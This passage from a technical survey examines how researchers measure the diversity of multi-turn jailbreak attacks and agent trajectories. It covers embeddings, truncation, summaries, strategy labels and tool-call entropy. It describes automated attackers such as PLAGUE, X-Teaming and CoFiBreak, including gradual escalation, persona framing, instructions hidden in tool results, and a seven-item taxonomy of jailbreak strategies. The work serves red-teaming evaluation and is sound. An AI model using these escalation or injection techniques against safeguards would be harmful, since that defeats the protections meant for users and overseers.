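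Tool output causes a similar problem if an action and its result share one string, as in the benchmark-subset study, because the result can be much longer than the action. Embedding the two separately, as Gill and colleagues did, gives each the same weight. They also tested actions and observations on their own, and with the plain mean, actions alone came within 0.03 of the AUROC for both together in eight of nine cases. It therefore seems reasonable for a diversity score meant to describe the agent to leave out tool results, or even to compare only tool names.

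Even without boilerplate, averages of many steps tend to drift towards each other. Take two trajectories $A$ and $B$ of $T$ steps each, with embeddings of length 1. Let $w$ be the average cosine between two different steps of the same trajectory, and $b$ the average cosine between a step of $A$ and a step of $B$. If $w$ is the same for both, then

$$\cos(\mathbf{m}_A, \mathbf{m}_B) = \frac{b}{w + (1-w)/T}$$

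As $T$ grows, the denominator shrinks and the two means look more alike, although the individual steps are as different as before. With $w = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the distance falls as follows:

| Steps per trajectory | Distance between the means |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 45 | 0.22 |

Averaging cancels out the differences between individual steps and leaves only each trajectory's typical content. Under these assumptions, an attacker whose conversations last three turns would get a higher diversity score than one whose conversations last ten, even if their messages were equally varied. The score drops as trajectories get longer, mostly over the first ten steps, so the effect matters for conversations as well as agents. The coding agents in the benchmark-subset study averaged 26 to 70 steps per task, a range in which adding steps changes the score little.

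Neither the benchmark-subset study nor *Divergent Paths* reports how the distance between pooled vectors changes with length, so neither shows how large this effect is in practice. The AUROC scores don't show it either, because a classifier can succeed on small differences that point consistently in one direction, while a diversity score depends on how large the differences are.

Researchers could check whether pooled distance depends on length by plotting it against the number of turns or steps. They could also skip the rescaling in cosine distance and use $1 - \mathbf{m}_A \cdot \mathbf{m}_B$, which equals the average cosine distance over all pairs of one step from $A$ and one from $B$. This removes the dependence on length, but two identical trajectories then get a distance above zero whenever the steps within them differ. Comparing only conversations of similar length avoids both problems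 but discards some pairs.

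## Embedding the whole transcript, and what truncation removes

Pooling and turn-aligned distance usually embed each message separately, so a message's vector doesn't reflect earlier messages. Whole-transcript embedding avoids this by joining the messages into one text and encoding that text as a single vector.

Context matters most for messages that mean little alone. The first user in the detective-novel example ends by asking who did it. Alone, that question could refer to any crime. The encoder updates each token's vector using the tokens around it, so in a full transcript the vectors for the question can reflect the novel, the country house and the surviving guests. Attack conversations often depend on context in the same way. For example, *SEMA* instructs its attacker to write a last message that should get the same answer as the original request when it follows the earlier messages.

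A single embedding also needs no rule for aligning or weighting turns, and it keeps some information about turn order, which a plain average of turn embeddings discards. Most encoders take each token's position into account, so the same messages in a different order usually produce a different vector.

The drawback is the encoder's length limit, because many encoders drop all the text beyond it.

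### What the published scores embed

*PLAGUE* (2025) embeds the most text. It builds multi-turn attacks by planning the conversation, setting up harmless-looking context, and then making repeated attempts at the goal. To measure diversity, it runs three trials on HarmBench, keeps the successful dialogues, and embeds each one in full, including the target's replies, with MiniLMv2. The score is the mean pairwise distance between dialogues on the same goal, not divided by two.

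The printed formula divides by each vector's squared length instead of its length. That makes no difference for encoders that return vectors of length 1. With vectors of length 5, though, two dialogues with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would get a diversity of 0.97 instead of 0.20, so the squares are probably a misprint.

Goals with fewer than two successes drop out, so each remaining goal contributes either one pair or three. As a result, two attackers may be scored on different sets of goals. *PLAGUE* found that ActorBreaker, which other papers call ActorAttack, was more diverse than its own attacker. Against OpenAI's o3, a strict yes-or-no judge counted ActorBreaker as successful on 31.8% of goals and PLAGUE on 66.2%. If those rates held in each diversity trial and the trials were independent, ActorBreaker would succeed at least twice on 24% of goals and PLAGUE on 73%. If each attacker succeeded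 on the same goals every time, the figures would be 32% and 66%. In both cases, ActorBreaker's score would cover less than half as many goals as PLAGUE's, and probably the easier ones.

*X-Teaming* calculated its attack-level score from 40 randomly chosen harmful behaviours. For each behaviour, it embedded three random "successful attacker queries" with MiniLMv2 and compared the three pairs, so the score averages 120 distances. It is unclear what "query" means here. Elsewhere in the paper, it means the attacker's message at one turn, so the score may compare only the messages that finally succeeded. It may instead compare all the attacker's messages from each conversation, joined together. If it covers only the final messages, the encoder's length limit hardly matters, but the score doesn't measure how the conversations reached that point.

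*SEMA* reports the same diversity scores for X-Teaming and ActorAttack as *X-Teaming* does, so the researchers most likely copied them instead of measuring again. SEMA's own score is comparable to these only if it was computed on the same kind of text, and the description in *X-Teaming* doesn't make clear what text was embedded. SEMA's attacker writes all its turns at once, before the target replies, so the natural text to embed is those turns joined together.

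Song and colleagues embed joined scripts, without the replies, when they train the CoFiBreak attacker. They use the encoder text-embedding-3-large and remove the intent from the vectors before comparing them. The attacker writes 28 scripts for one intent, and each sufficiently effective script earns a reward equal to its distance from the most similar other one. A second reward is the script's average distance to the 16 most similar scripts from recent training steps.

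Distance to the nearest neighbour penalises duplicates that mean pairwise distance can miss. In the example about bread and the museum, sending each of two messages twice raised the mean pairwise distance from 0.59 to 0.67, but lowered the average distance to the nearest neighbour from 0.27 to 0 because every message had an exact copy.

Rewarding distance between joined scripts also made individual messages more varied. In the ablations, either embedding reward alone raised the turn-aligned distance from 0.177 to between 0.21 and 0.23, about halfway to the 0.259 reached with both. The evaluation used a different encoder from training, so the gains weren't just due to quirks of the training encoder.

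| Score | Text embedded | Encoder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAGUE | Full dialogue, with replies | MiniLMv2 | Up to three successful attacks per goal |
| X-Teaming, attack level | "Attacker queries", one message or several | MiniLMv2 | Three successful attacks per behaviour |
| CoFiBreak, training reward | Attacker messages joined, no replies | text-embedding-3-large | Nearest neighbours among effective scripts |

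None of the three descriptions gives the encoder's token limit. CoFiBreak's scripts are short enough to fit easily, but the limit could greatly affect the two MiniLMv2 scores.

### What truncation removes

MiniLMv2 is a family of small models, and encoders built on MiniLM can have different input limits. The popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Song and colleagues use for evaluation, drops everything after 256 tokens by default, although the underlying network can process 512. *SEMA-Auto* used a limit of 512 with a related model. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large accepts 8,191 tokens.

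The standard software for the MiniLM encoders drops excess text without raising an error, so a researcher using one of these small local encoders could score a set of transcripts without noticing that most of the text is missing. OpenAI's service instead rejects a text that is too long.

Suppose a conversation has five turns, each with a 60-token attacker message and a 400-token reply, for 2,300 tokens. An encoder with a 256-token limit covers the first attacker message and 196 tokens of the first reply, which is 11% of the text. If two conversations open similarly and then diverge, their vectors will be nearly identical. The diversity score therefore measures how varied the openings are, and the openings of an escalating attack are usually harmless.

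Leaving out the replies reduces the text to 300 tokens. The encoder then covers the first four attacker messages and 16 tokens of the fifth. The missing 15% is most of the last message, which usually contains the harmful request.

| Text | Tokens | Share within 256 tokens | Share within 512 tokens | Share within 8,191 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker messages only | 300 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
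| Attacker messages and replies | 2,300 | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| Agent trajectory | 60,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 14% |

Even the largest of these windows covers only a small part of a long agent trajectory. If the 60,000 tokens are spread over 40 steps of 1,500 tokens, the encoder reads no further than the sixth step. Attempts at the same task often begin with the same instructions and the same first look at the files, so the part that fits may be the least varied.

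Real attack conversations are about as long as the invented one, or longer. *X-Teaming* reports the average length of successful attacks on eight targets. Dividing that length by the average number of turns gives a rough length per turn.

| Target | Tokens | Turns | Tokens per turn | Share within 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on SafeMTData | 1,647 | 4.32 | 381 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,987 | 4.55 | 437 | 13% |
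| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,070 | 3.39 | 611 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,364 | 4.52 | 523 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 2,649 | 4.31 | 615 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,052 | 4.95 | 617 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,357 | 4.00 | 1,089 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5,330 | 3.96 | 1,346 | 5% |

The average turn is longer than 256 tokens for every target, so an encoder with a 256-token limit would rarely reach the second attacker message. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes much longer replies than the Llama models, so with the same attacker, the encoder would also cover a smaller share of the conversation when the target is Gemini.

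Truncation could affect one of the main findings in *PLAGUE*, that the planning phase drives most of the gain in diversity. Replacing PLAGUE's planner with ActorBreaker's raised diversity by 15.47%, with hardly any loss in attack success. But PLAGUE's plan has only two steps, and the attacker follows only the first before the final phase takes over, so the planner mainly shapes the opening. In the paper's example conversation, the opening message has about 20 words and the target's reply about 220, many of them technical terms that split into several tokens. A 256-token window would probably end inside that first reply. With such an encoder, the planner would appear to account for nearly all the diversity, however much the later messages varied. The finding may still be correct, but the experiment can't show it unless the encoder covered the whole dialogue.

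### Why a longer window is not enough

An encoder that accepts the whole transcript still has to represent it in one vector, so a difference between two conversations counts for less when they share a lot of other text. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose two transcripts are identical except for a share $f$ of their tokens, and the embedding is the average of the token vectors. Suppose also that the average vectors of the shared part and of the two differing parts have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine distance is then

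$$d = \frac{f^2}{(1-f)^2 + f^2}$$

The table applies this formula to the conversation of 2,300 tokens and to the agent trajectory of 60,000.

| What differs | Text embedded | $f$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker message | Attacker messages only | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| One attacker message | Full dialogue | 0.026 | 0.0007 |
| One attacker message and its reply | Full dialogue | 0.20 | 0.059 |
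| One 60-token message | Agent trajectory | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

If the target gives the same replies in both conversations, including those replies makes the distance between the conversations about 80 times smaller. If its reply changes with the message, the distance is the same as for the attacker messages alone. Including replies therefore hides differences between attacks mainly when the target answers different messages in similar ways, as it does when it refuses. Real encoders don't simply average token vectors, and a changed message can affect the vectors of the tokens around it, so the actual distances may be larger.

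An encoder may also give some parts of a text more weight than others. Many documents state their subject at the beginning, so an encoder trained on them could learn to rely on the opening. The weighting may also depend on how the encoder produces its vector, since some encoders average all the token vectors and others return the vector of the first or last token. If the opening gets extra weight, the embedding will favour the harmless start of an attack even when the window is long enough to include the rest.

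Researchers can use their own transcripts to test whether an encoder treats all turns equally. They can replace one message with an unrelated message of the same length, measure how far the embedding moves, and repeat this for each turn. If the encoder treats turns equally, the embedding should move about as far wherever the replacement falls.

Length can affect the score even when nothing is truncated, because an encoder that averages token vectors probably shows some of the same drift as pooled steps. Conversation lengths in the *X-Teaming* table differ threefold across targets, so an attacker's diversity score could change between targets only because one writes longer replies.

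Results from very long conversations also need careful interpretation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three language-model agents talk freely for 200 to 1,000 rounds and used text-embedding-3-large to measure the distance between independent runs. When they raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which makes word choice more random, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold, and the distance between its runs fell from 0.27 to 0.04.

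Kong and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of meaning, but the encoder is another possible explanation. Text generated at temperature 2 is often incoherent, and the encoder may place long stretches of nearly random words in one small region, whatever the words are. Kong and colleagues saw a similar problem in the opposite direction when they trained a model to produce more varied text. The model began to repeat sequences, many of them nonsense, but each run repeated different ones, so the distance between runs rose. Broken attacks could mislead a red team in the same way, by looking either very similar or very varied. Reading a few transcripts from both ends of the range would reveal the problem.

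### Whether to include the replies

The score should include the target's replies if a developer wants to know how varied the target's failures are, but the replies mostly add noise if the score is meant to describe the attacker.

Including replies also requires choosing which record to use. When the target refuses or gives a poor answer in PLAGUE's second phase, the attacker removes that turn from the target's conversation history but keeps it in its own. *PLAGUE* doesn't specify which version its diversity score uses. The target's version omits failed attempts, so only the attacker's version shows how many approaches the attacker tried.

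*X-Teaming* released XGuard-Train, a set of 30,695 multi-turn conversations for training models to refuse. Where an attack had succeeded, a language model replaced the harmful answers with refusals. It was instructed to explain why the request is unsafe, decline it, and fit the reply to the conversation. Many of the refusals will therefore share a structure, and a diversity score for the full transcripts would partly measure their wording. Embedding only the attacker's messages seems a better way to find duplicates in such a dataset.

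The choice also matters when researchers compare people with simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four language models, and had GPT-4o play each participant in a parallel experiment. They found the simulated users far more homogeneous than the real ones. In each trial, a participant wrote one opening prompt, received a reply from all four models, and then continued each conversation separately. The 8,473 human conversations therefore contain only about 2,120 separately written openings. An encoder that reads little more than the opening would give the four conversations from one trial very similar embeddings, even if they later diverged.

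Including the models' replies could also blur the comparison between the two groups. Both groups talked to the same kinds of models, and Kirk and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models were more verbose. In a full transcript, a smaller share of the text would then come from the people or simulators under study. For questions about users or attackers, it is safer to embed only their own messages.

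When the purpose is unclear, reporting diversity both with and without the target's replies takes little extra work. If a set of attacks looks varied only when the replies are included, the variety probably comes from the target. If it looks varied only without them, the target is probably giving similar answers to different attacks, or its long replies are diluting the differences.

### Keeping more of the conversation

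An attack's harmful request usually comes late, which is a reason to embed the last 256 tokens instead of the first. In the five-turn example, however, the last reply alone has 400 tokens, so the last 256 contain nothing the attacker wrote. Successful attacks on one intent also end with similar answers, which would make the attacks look more alike than they are. Keeping the end works better when only the attacker's messages are embedded, because it removes just the first 44 of the 300 tokens, which are most of the opening message.

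Another option is to give every message an equal share of the window. With ten messages and 256 tokens, each message keeps about 25 tokens. Every message then contributes to the embedding, but only through its first sentence or so.

**Chunking.** Researchers can split a transcript into chunks that fit the model's input limit, embed each chunk, then average the vectors or compare matching chunks. The 2,300-token dialogue makes nine chunks of up to 256 tokens, and the 60,000-token trajectory makes eight of up to 8,191. Fixed-length chunks cut messages in the middle, so splitting between turns is usually better.

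Kong and colleagues split each run into chunks of ten rounds and compare each chunk with the same-numbered chunk from other runs. This is turn-aligned distance with a larger unit, so a message that shifts by one or two rounds usually stays in the same chunk. The method still needs runs of similar length, as in these experiments.

Even a single chunk may exceed text-embedding-3-large's input limit. If each of the three agents speaks once per round, a ten-round chunk contains about 30 messages. At up to 200 tokens each, the messages fit within the limit, but at up to 1,500 tokens each, which the researchers also tested, they could total 45,000 tokens. The paper refers in one place to embedding the text of each chunk and in another to a mean embedding for it. If the researchers averaged message vectors, the limit would matter much less.

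Chunking also makes it easier to control for length. Kong and colleagues compared early and late parts of their runs using blocks with the same number of tokens. They measured semantic diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. The normalised score fell by 0.020 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038) between the early and late phases. The drop is small, but differences in text length can't explain it. They also compared the models' conversations with human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and token budget, and the human discussions scored 0.313 higher. Red-teaming studies could also compare attackers on equal amounts of text.

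Embedding chunks after a full-context pass, often called late chunking, keeps the context that ordinary chunking loses. A long-context encoder processes the whole transcript once and produces a vector for every token. The researcher then averages the token vectors within each chunk or turn. The vector for "who did it?" can therefore reflect the earlier questions about the novel, and researchers can still compare the conversations turn by turn.

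The method works only if the whole transcript fits in the encoder's window and the researcher can get the individual token vectors, which a hosted service such as OpenAI's doesn't return. It may also make the turns of a conversation look more alike, because each token vector includes information from the rest of the transcript. An unusual message in the middle of an ordinary conversation could then stand out less than it would alone.

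**Dropping tool output** often removes the most text from agent trajectories for the least loss. If each of the 40 steps in the 60,000-token trajectory has 150 tokens of the agent's own text and 1,350 of tool results, removing the results shortens it to 6,000 tokens, which fit into a single text-embedding-3-large embedding. Gill and colleagues' results suggest that the loss is often small, at least for predicting success.

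Tool results still matter when an attack reaches the agent through them, for instance as hidden instructions in a web page. A researcher could then keep the attack text and shorten the rest of the result. This preserves the differences between such attacks without filling the window with the surrounding content.

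## Embedding a plan, a summary or strategy labels instead

Researchers can compare short descriptions of transcripts instead of shortened transcripts. Each description may be a plan written before the attack, a summary written afterwards, or a list of strategies chosen from a fixed set.

A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, but a 100-token description of it fits within the input limit of any encoder discussed so far. The description also leaves out repeated commands, stock refusals and web pages.

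Researchers can also choose what the description covers. For example, they can instruct a language model to describe only how the user behaved, whereas most encoders offer no way to ignore the topic. The table shows invented descriptions of the three users who want to know how a detective novel ends.

| User | "What is the conversation about?" | "How does the user try to get the answer?" |
|---|---|---|
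| First | The ending of a novel set in a country house | Asks harmless background questions, then narrows them down |
| Second | The ending of a novel set in a country house | Proposes a game and gives the assistant a role |
| Third | The ending of a novel set on a ship | Asks harmless background questions, then narrows them down |

The question about topic makes the first two users identical, and the question about behaviour makes the first and third identical.

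### Scoring the plans of an attack

Before each conversation, the X-Teaming attacker writes a plan with a persona, a context, an approach and a turn-by-turn outline. To measure the plans' diversity, *X-Teaming* samples ten at random per harmful behaviour, embeds the persona, context and approach with MiniLMv2, and compares the embeddings. It reports a mean diversity of 0.702, against 0.278 for ActorAttack. The ten plans for writing a technical support scam script averaged 0.82, and their personas included a drama teacher and an ethical hacker.

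The two attackers' scores come from embedding different kinds of text. For ActorAttack, the researchers embedded actor–relationship pairs from a published dataset. If those relationships all describe links to the same harmful goal, they probably share more wording than X-Teaming's personas do.

X-Teaming's lead over ActorAttack is smaller when the score covers the attackers' messages instead of their plans. X-Teaming's diversity drops from 0.702 for plans to 0.466 for messages, while ActorAttack's rises slightly to 0.288, so the ratio shrinks from 2.5 to 1.6. The plans may be more varied than the attacks that follow from them. Length could also explain part of the drop, because a plan's persona, context and approach often total fewer than twenty words, and Tava found that shorter texts tend to lie farther apart.

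A plan records what the attacker intended, which can differ from what happened in the conversation. X-Teaming's planner writes plans in sets of ten and is given the earlier sets so that it can avoid repeating them. A different model then writes the messages, and an optimiser rewrites the ones that make the target less compliant. If the planned turns run out before the attack succeeds, the planner adds more and changes the approach.

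Many of the plans may also never be needed. A successful attack took fewer than three plans on average against six of the eight targets, but 11 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plan-level score therefore measures the variety of plans available to the attacker, which can be far greater than the variety it uses.

The score also omits the turn-by-turn outline, the only part of the plan that sets out an escalation path, so two plans with different personas but the same outline would count as very different. Scoring plans is still useful because a tester can discard near-duplicates before paying to run the conversations.

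### Summarising conversations before embedding them

A summary written after the conversation can describe what actually happened. The method became well known through studies of ordinary chatbot use. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic finds patterns in large numbers of Claude conversations without staff having to read them. The pipeline has four main steps:

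1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. An encoder embeds the answers.
3. The k-means algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of *k* centres.
4. A larger language model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. At the same prices, summarising 100,000 agent transcripts of 60,000 tokens each would cost about $1,500.

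*Urania* (2025), which adds formal privacy guarantees to a similar pipeline, gives a reason for summarising other than length. Summaries bring conversations with similar content but different structure closer together. That helps with finding common topics, but it is unsuitable for comparing escalation paths, because their structure distinguishes them.

Researchers have since applied the method to agents. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises each action separately, dropping task details but keeping its purpose. It then embeds the summaries and looks for behaviour more common in one group of agents than in another. Because each action has its own vector, a researcher could also pool the vectors or compare them step by step.

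Other systems summarise only what went wrong:

- *ProbeLLM* (2026) joins each problem to a description of the model's error, so that failures of the same kind end up close together. The problem text is still in the embedding, so topic still counts.
- *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied dialogues in which agents had to cooperate and failed. GPT-4o-mini wrote 700 descriptions, which the researchers clustered into 16 themes. They used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight, instead of a neural encoder.
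- *OmicsBench* (2026) clustered descriptions of failures by bioinformatics agents. A language model named each cluster after seeing its eight most central descriptions and three from its boundary.
- In Docent, the tool from Transluce, a model reads each transcript with one question in mind, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a later step then groups the answers, for instance by cause.

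All of these systems find groups and don't measure diversity, but a researcher could compute the mean pairwise distance between embeddings of the same kind of summary.

### How well summaries work

Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 summaries against the conversations, and 96% were accurate. They also generated 19,476 conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations. A red team's data is mostly about harmful subjects, so the 84% figure is more relevant to it.

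Both tests used topic categories, so they don't show whether summaries of behaviour would group attacks by strategy. They also don't compare the summaries with embeddings of the raw conversations. *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2024) made that comparison for general text, and summarising did not consistently improve the clusters. It could still help with attack transcripts, which are often too long for the encoder.

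The clustering step may be a weak point too. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) used a language model to write reports on errors in generated text, then compared the groups produced by different methods with a human annotator's. Classic clustering methods agreed poorly with the annotator. Having a language model build up the groups cumulatively gave much better agreement. Apparently, two descriptions can be close in an embedding space even when a person wouldn't consider them the same problem.

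A language model can also compare descriptions directly. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses agents' failures, has a model judge whether two failures have the same mechanism. A diversity score could be the share of pairs that the model labels as different. For 100 conversations, that would take 4,950 judgements, whereas an encoder would compute only 100 embeddings.

### How summaries can distort a diversity score

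The summary prompt determines which differences count, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Asking for more detail will probably raise the diversity score, because longer summaries can differ on more points of substance. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same prompt and summarising model.

Summaries also tend to share a style, which makes their embeddings more alike. Every example summary that Tamkin and colleagues print opens with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". In one 27-word example, those nine words are a third of the text. Under the simple averaging model used earlier for transcripts, two such summaries with nothing else in common would be 0.80 apart instead of 1. If every summary has the same opening, deleting it before embedding is an easy fix.

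Shared style is harder to remove when it isn't a fixed phrase. ProbeAgent reduces the direction that all descriptions of agent failures share in the embedding space. A common way to do this is to subtract the average vector, which works for clustering but can ruin a diversity score. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average of the $n$ summaries under study, and the resulting vectors have equal length. They must sum to zero, so their mean pairwise distance is always

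$$D = 1 + \frac{1}{n-1}$$

Ten summaries score 1.11 no matter how similar or varied they are, so the average should come from a separate reference set. That set should be the same for every attacker in the comparison.

**Omissions.** The most common fault Tamkin and colleagues found was that summaries of long conversations about several topics left out some of the user's requests, usually keeping the more harmful ones. Summarizing an escalating attack this way would remove the harmless opening and keep the harmful goal, which all attacks with the same intent share. The summaries would then understate the differences between the attacks.

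**Summaries can be inaccurate.** In one of the Clio examples, a user asks for a caption about video marketing, and the summary calls it digital marketing. In another, the summary of the user's request lists examples, such as time and money, that the user never mentioned. These probably come from the assistant's reply, so a summary meant to describe only the user can still include material from the assistant.

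Asking the model what the agent did wrong may also lead it to describe a mistake where there was none. OmicsBench set aside three of its clusters because they showed no failure by the agents. *The Collaboration Tax* used a neutral prompt that listed no types of failure, which avoids steering the model towards particular ones, although every dialogue in that sample had failed.

Researchers can estimate how much of a score is noise by summarising each transcript twice and measuring the distance between the two summaries. If two summaries of the same conversation are typically 0.10 apart, a distance of 0.12 between two conversations is weak evidence that they differ.

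### Comparing strategy labels

Labels avoid differences in wording altogether, because the judge can only choose from a fixed list. Song and colleagues use seven strategies to train the CoFiBreak attacker:

- gradual escalation
- role and scene manipulation
- logical exploits
- injection and mandates
- obfuscation and encoding
- output format and manipulation
- framing, authority and emotional pressure

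A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads all the attacker's messages in one call and lists zero or more strategies for each turn. For each label, the judge must quote at least 15 consecutive characters from that turn, and the program discards any label whose quotation doesn't appear there. This check removed 0.7% to 1.7% of the labels during training. It doesn't catch real quotations that fail to show the strategy.

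The next step turns the labels into a distribution. If $n_{i,k}$ is the number of turns in conversation $i$ that use strategy $k$, then

$$p_{i,k} = \frac{n_{i,k}}{\sum_{k'} n_{i,k'}}$$

A five-turn attack that uses one strategy in its first turn and another in the remaining four has a strategy distribution of 0.2 for the first, 0.8 for the second and 0 for the other five. The distribution doesn't record the order of the turns.

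The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much a set of distributions differ. It compares the entropy of the average distribution, $\bar{p}$, with the average entropy of the individual ones:

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is higher when a distribution is spread over more strategies. If every conversation has the same distribution, the two terms are equal and the divergence is 0. For two conversations, the divergence reaches its maximum of 1 when they have no strategy in common. The table compares the attack above, with values (0.2, 0.8, 0) for strategies A, B and C, with four other attacks.

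| Other attack | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Same strategies, opposite proportions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Same opening strategy, then C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Only C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The divergence gives one number for a whole group, so using it directly as a reward would give all 28 attacks on an intent the same amount. Song and colleagues instead give each attack its own share:

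$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k}\log \bar{p}_k - \alpha H(p_i)$$

The first term is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. The second term penalises an attack for mixing many strategies, with a strength set by $\alpha$. The average of $R_i$ over the group equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence only when $\alpha = 1$, and Song and colleagues used 0.3. In their ablations, raising $\alpha$ to 1 lowered the turn-aligned diversity from 0.259 to 0.244 and the first-attempt success rate from 66.7% to 51.3%.

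### Counting distinct strategies

Because an attacker trained on seven labels should do well when scored on the same seven, Song and colleagues evaluated it with a separate dictionary of 397 more specific strategies, compiled by another team. For each turn, an encoder finds the 20 entries closest to the message, and GPT-4o-mini picks the ones that apply, again with a quotation. Each strategy counts once per successful conversation.

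An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy. CoFiBreak's first attempts succeeded about twice as often as SEMA's against Claude Opus 4.6 on HarmBench, so a simple count of distinct strategies would favour CoFiBreak. Song and colleagues corrected for this with rarefaction, which ecologists use to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. They put each attacker's successful attacks in random order 80 times and calculated the average number of distinct strategies found after a given number of attacks.

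At the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratios are close to the one for turn-aligned distance on HarmBench, where CoFiBreak scores 2.1 times as high as SEMA. Because the two measures are quite different, their agreement makes it more likely that CoFiBreak is more varied than SEMA.

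But the size of the dictionary can change the results. Song and colleagues also merged the 397 entries into smaller sets, then counted the distinct strategies within one conversation.

| Attacker | 397 entries | 60 | 20 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 3.07 | 2.37 | 2.25 | 1.87 |
| TROJail | 2.91 | 2.39 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| SEMA | 2.67 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
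| X-Teaming | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

CoFiBreak leads at sizes of 397 and 20 entries, and TROJail leads narrowly at 60 and 7. The lower ranks stay the same, with X-Teaming well below SEMA at every size even though its turn-aligned distance on HarmBench is twice SEMA's. Both results can hold because the table counts strategies within a single conversation. Song and colleagues also cut X-Teaming from its default limit of seven turns to three, so it had fewer turns in which to show several strategies.

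Some labels in the dictionary describe the request as well as the technique. For example, "illicit source acquisition" covers questions about where to obtain prohibited goods, so whether it applies depends largely on the intent. This matters less when all the attackers work on the same intents, but label counts from different benchmarks may not be comparable.

A fixed list of strategies also can't show a new one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy can't accommodate strategies that emerge during training. A new technique gets either the nearest existing label or none. At most 1.17% of attacks in their main training run had no label, but that doesn't prove the seven strategies cover everything, because a category as broad as "framing, authority and emotional pressure" could include many techniques that a human tester would consider new.

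One remedy is to let the judge answer "other" and describe the technique in its own words. Researchers can then read or cluster those descriptions and add recurring techniques to the list. The 397-entry dictionary needs a further check, because the encoder passes only the nearest 20 strategies to the judge. Giving the judge the full dictionary for a few hundred turns would show how many labels the shortlist misses.

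## Comparing tool-use trajectories as sequences and graphs

Each tool call in an agent trajectory includes a tool name from a fixed list. These names serve as labels, so a program can compare two runs call by call without an encoder or a judge to assign labels.

An agent's behavior consists mostly of which tools it calls, in what order and with what arguments, and text embeddings can blur all three. For example, the airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, include the tools `cancel_reservation` and `get_reservation_details`. An encoder may place calls to these tools close together because they share much of their wording, although one cancels a booking and the other only reads it. Pooling step embeddings also discards the order of the calls. Comparing the tool calls directly treats the two tools as different symbols and keeps the order of the calls, however long the trajectory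 is.

### Entropy of tools, transitions and whole paths

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) proposes three such measures. VISTA is a toolkit in which a language model plays a customer and talks to the agent under test. The measures are applied to that agent's tool calls, so they measure the range of behaviour the simulated customer elicits. A red team could use them in the same way on a target agent.

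The entropy of tool use is the normalised entropy that *MultiBreak* computes over categories of harm, applied to tools instead. If $q_i$ is the share of all calls that go to tool $i$, and the agent has $N$ tools, then

$$\text{TDE} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log_2 q_i}{\log_2 N}$$

Transition entropy applies the same formula to the choice of the next tool. With $p_{ij}$ for the share of calls to tool $i$ that the agent follows with tool $j$, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of tools that have at least one successor,

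$$H_i = -\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}, \qquad \text{TE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|\,\log_2 N}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{R}} H_i$$

An agent that always calls the same tool after a given one scores 0.

Suppose an agent has four tools and makes three attempts at arranging a meeting with Ana. It never uses the fourth tool, `cancel_invite`.

| Run | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `get_contact` (Ana) | `search_calendar` (Ana, Monday) | `send_invite` (Ana, Monday) |
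| B | `get_contact` (Ana) | `search_calendar` (Ana, Tuesday) | `send_invite` (Ana, Tuesday) |
| C | `search_calendar` (Ana, Monday) | `get_contact` (Ana) | `send_invite` (Ana, Monday) |

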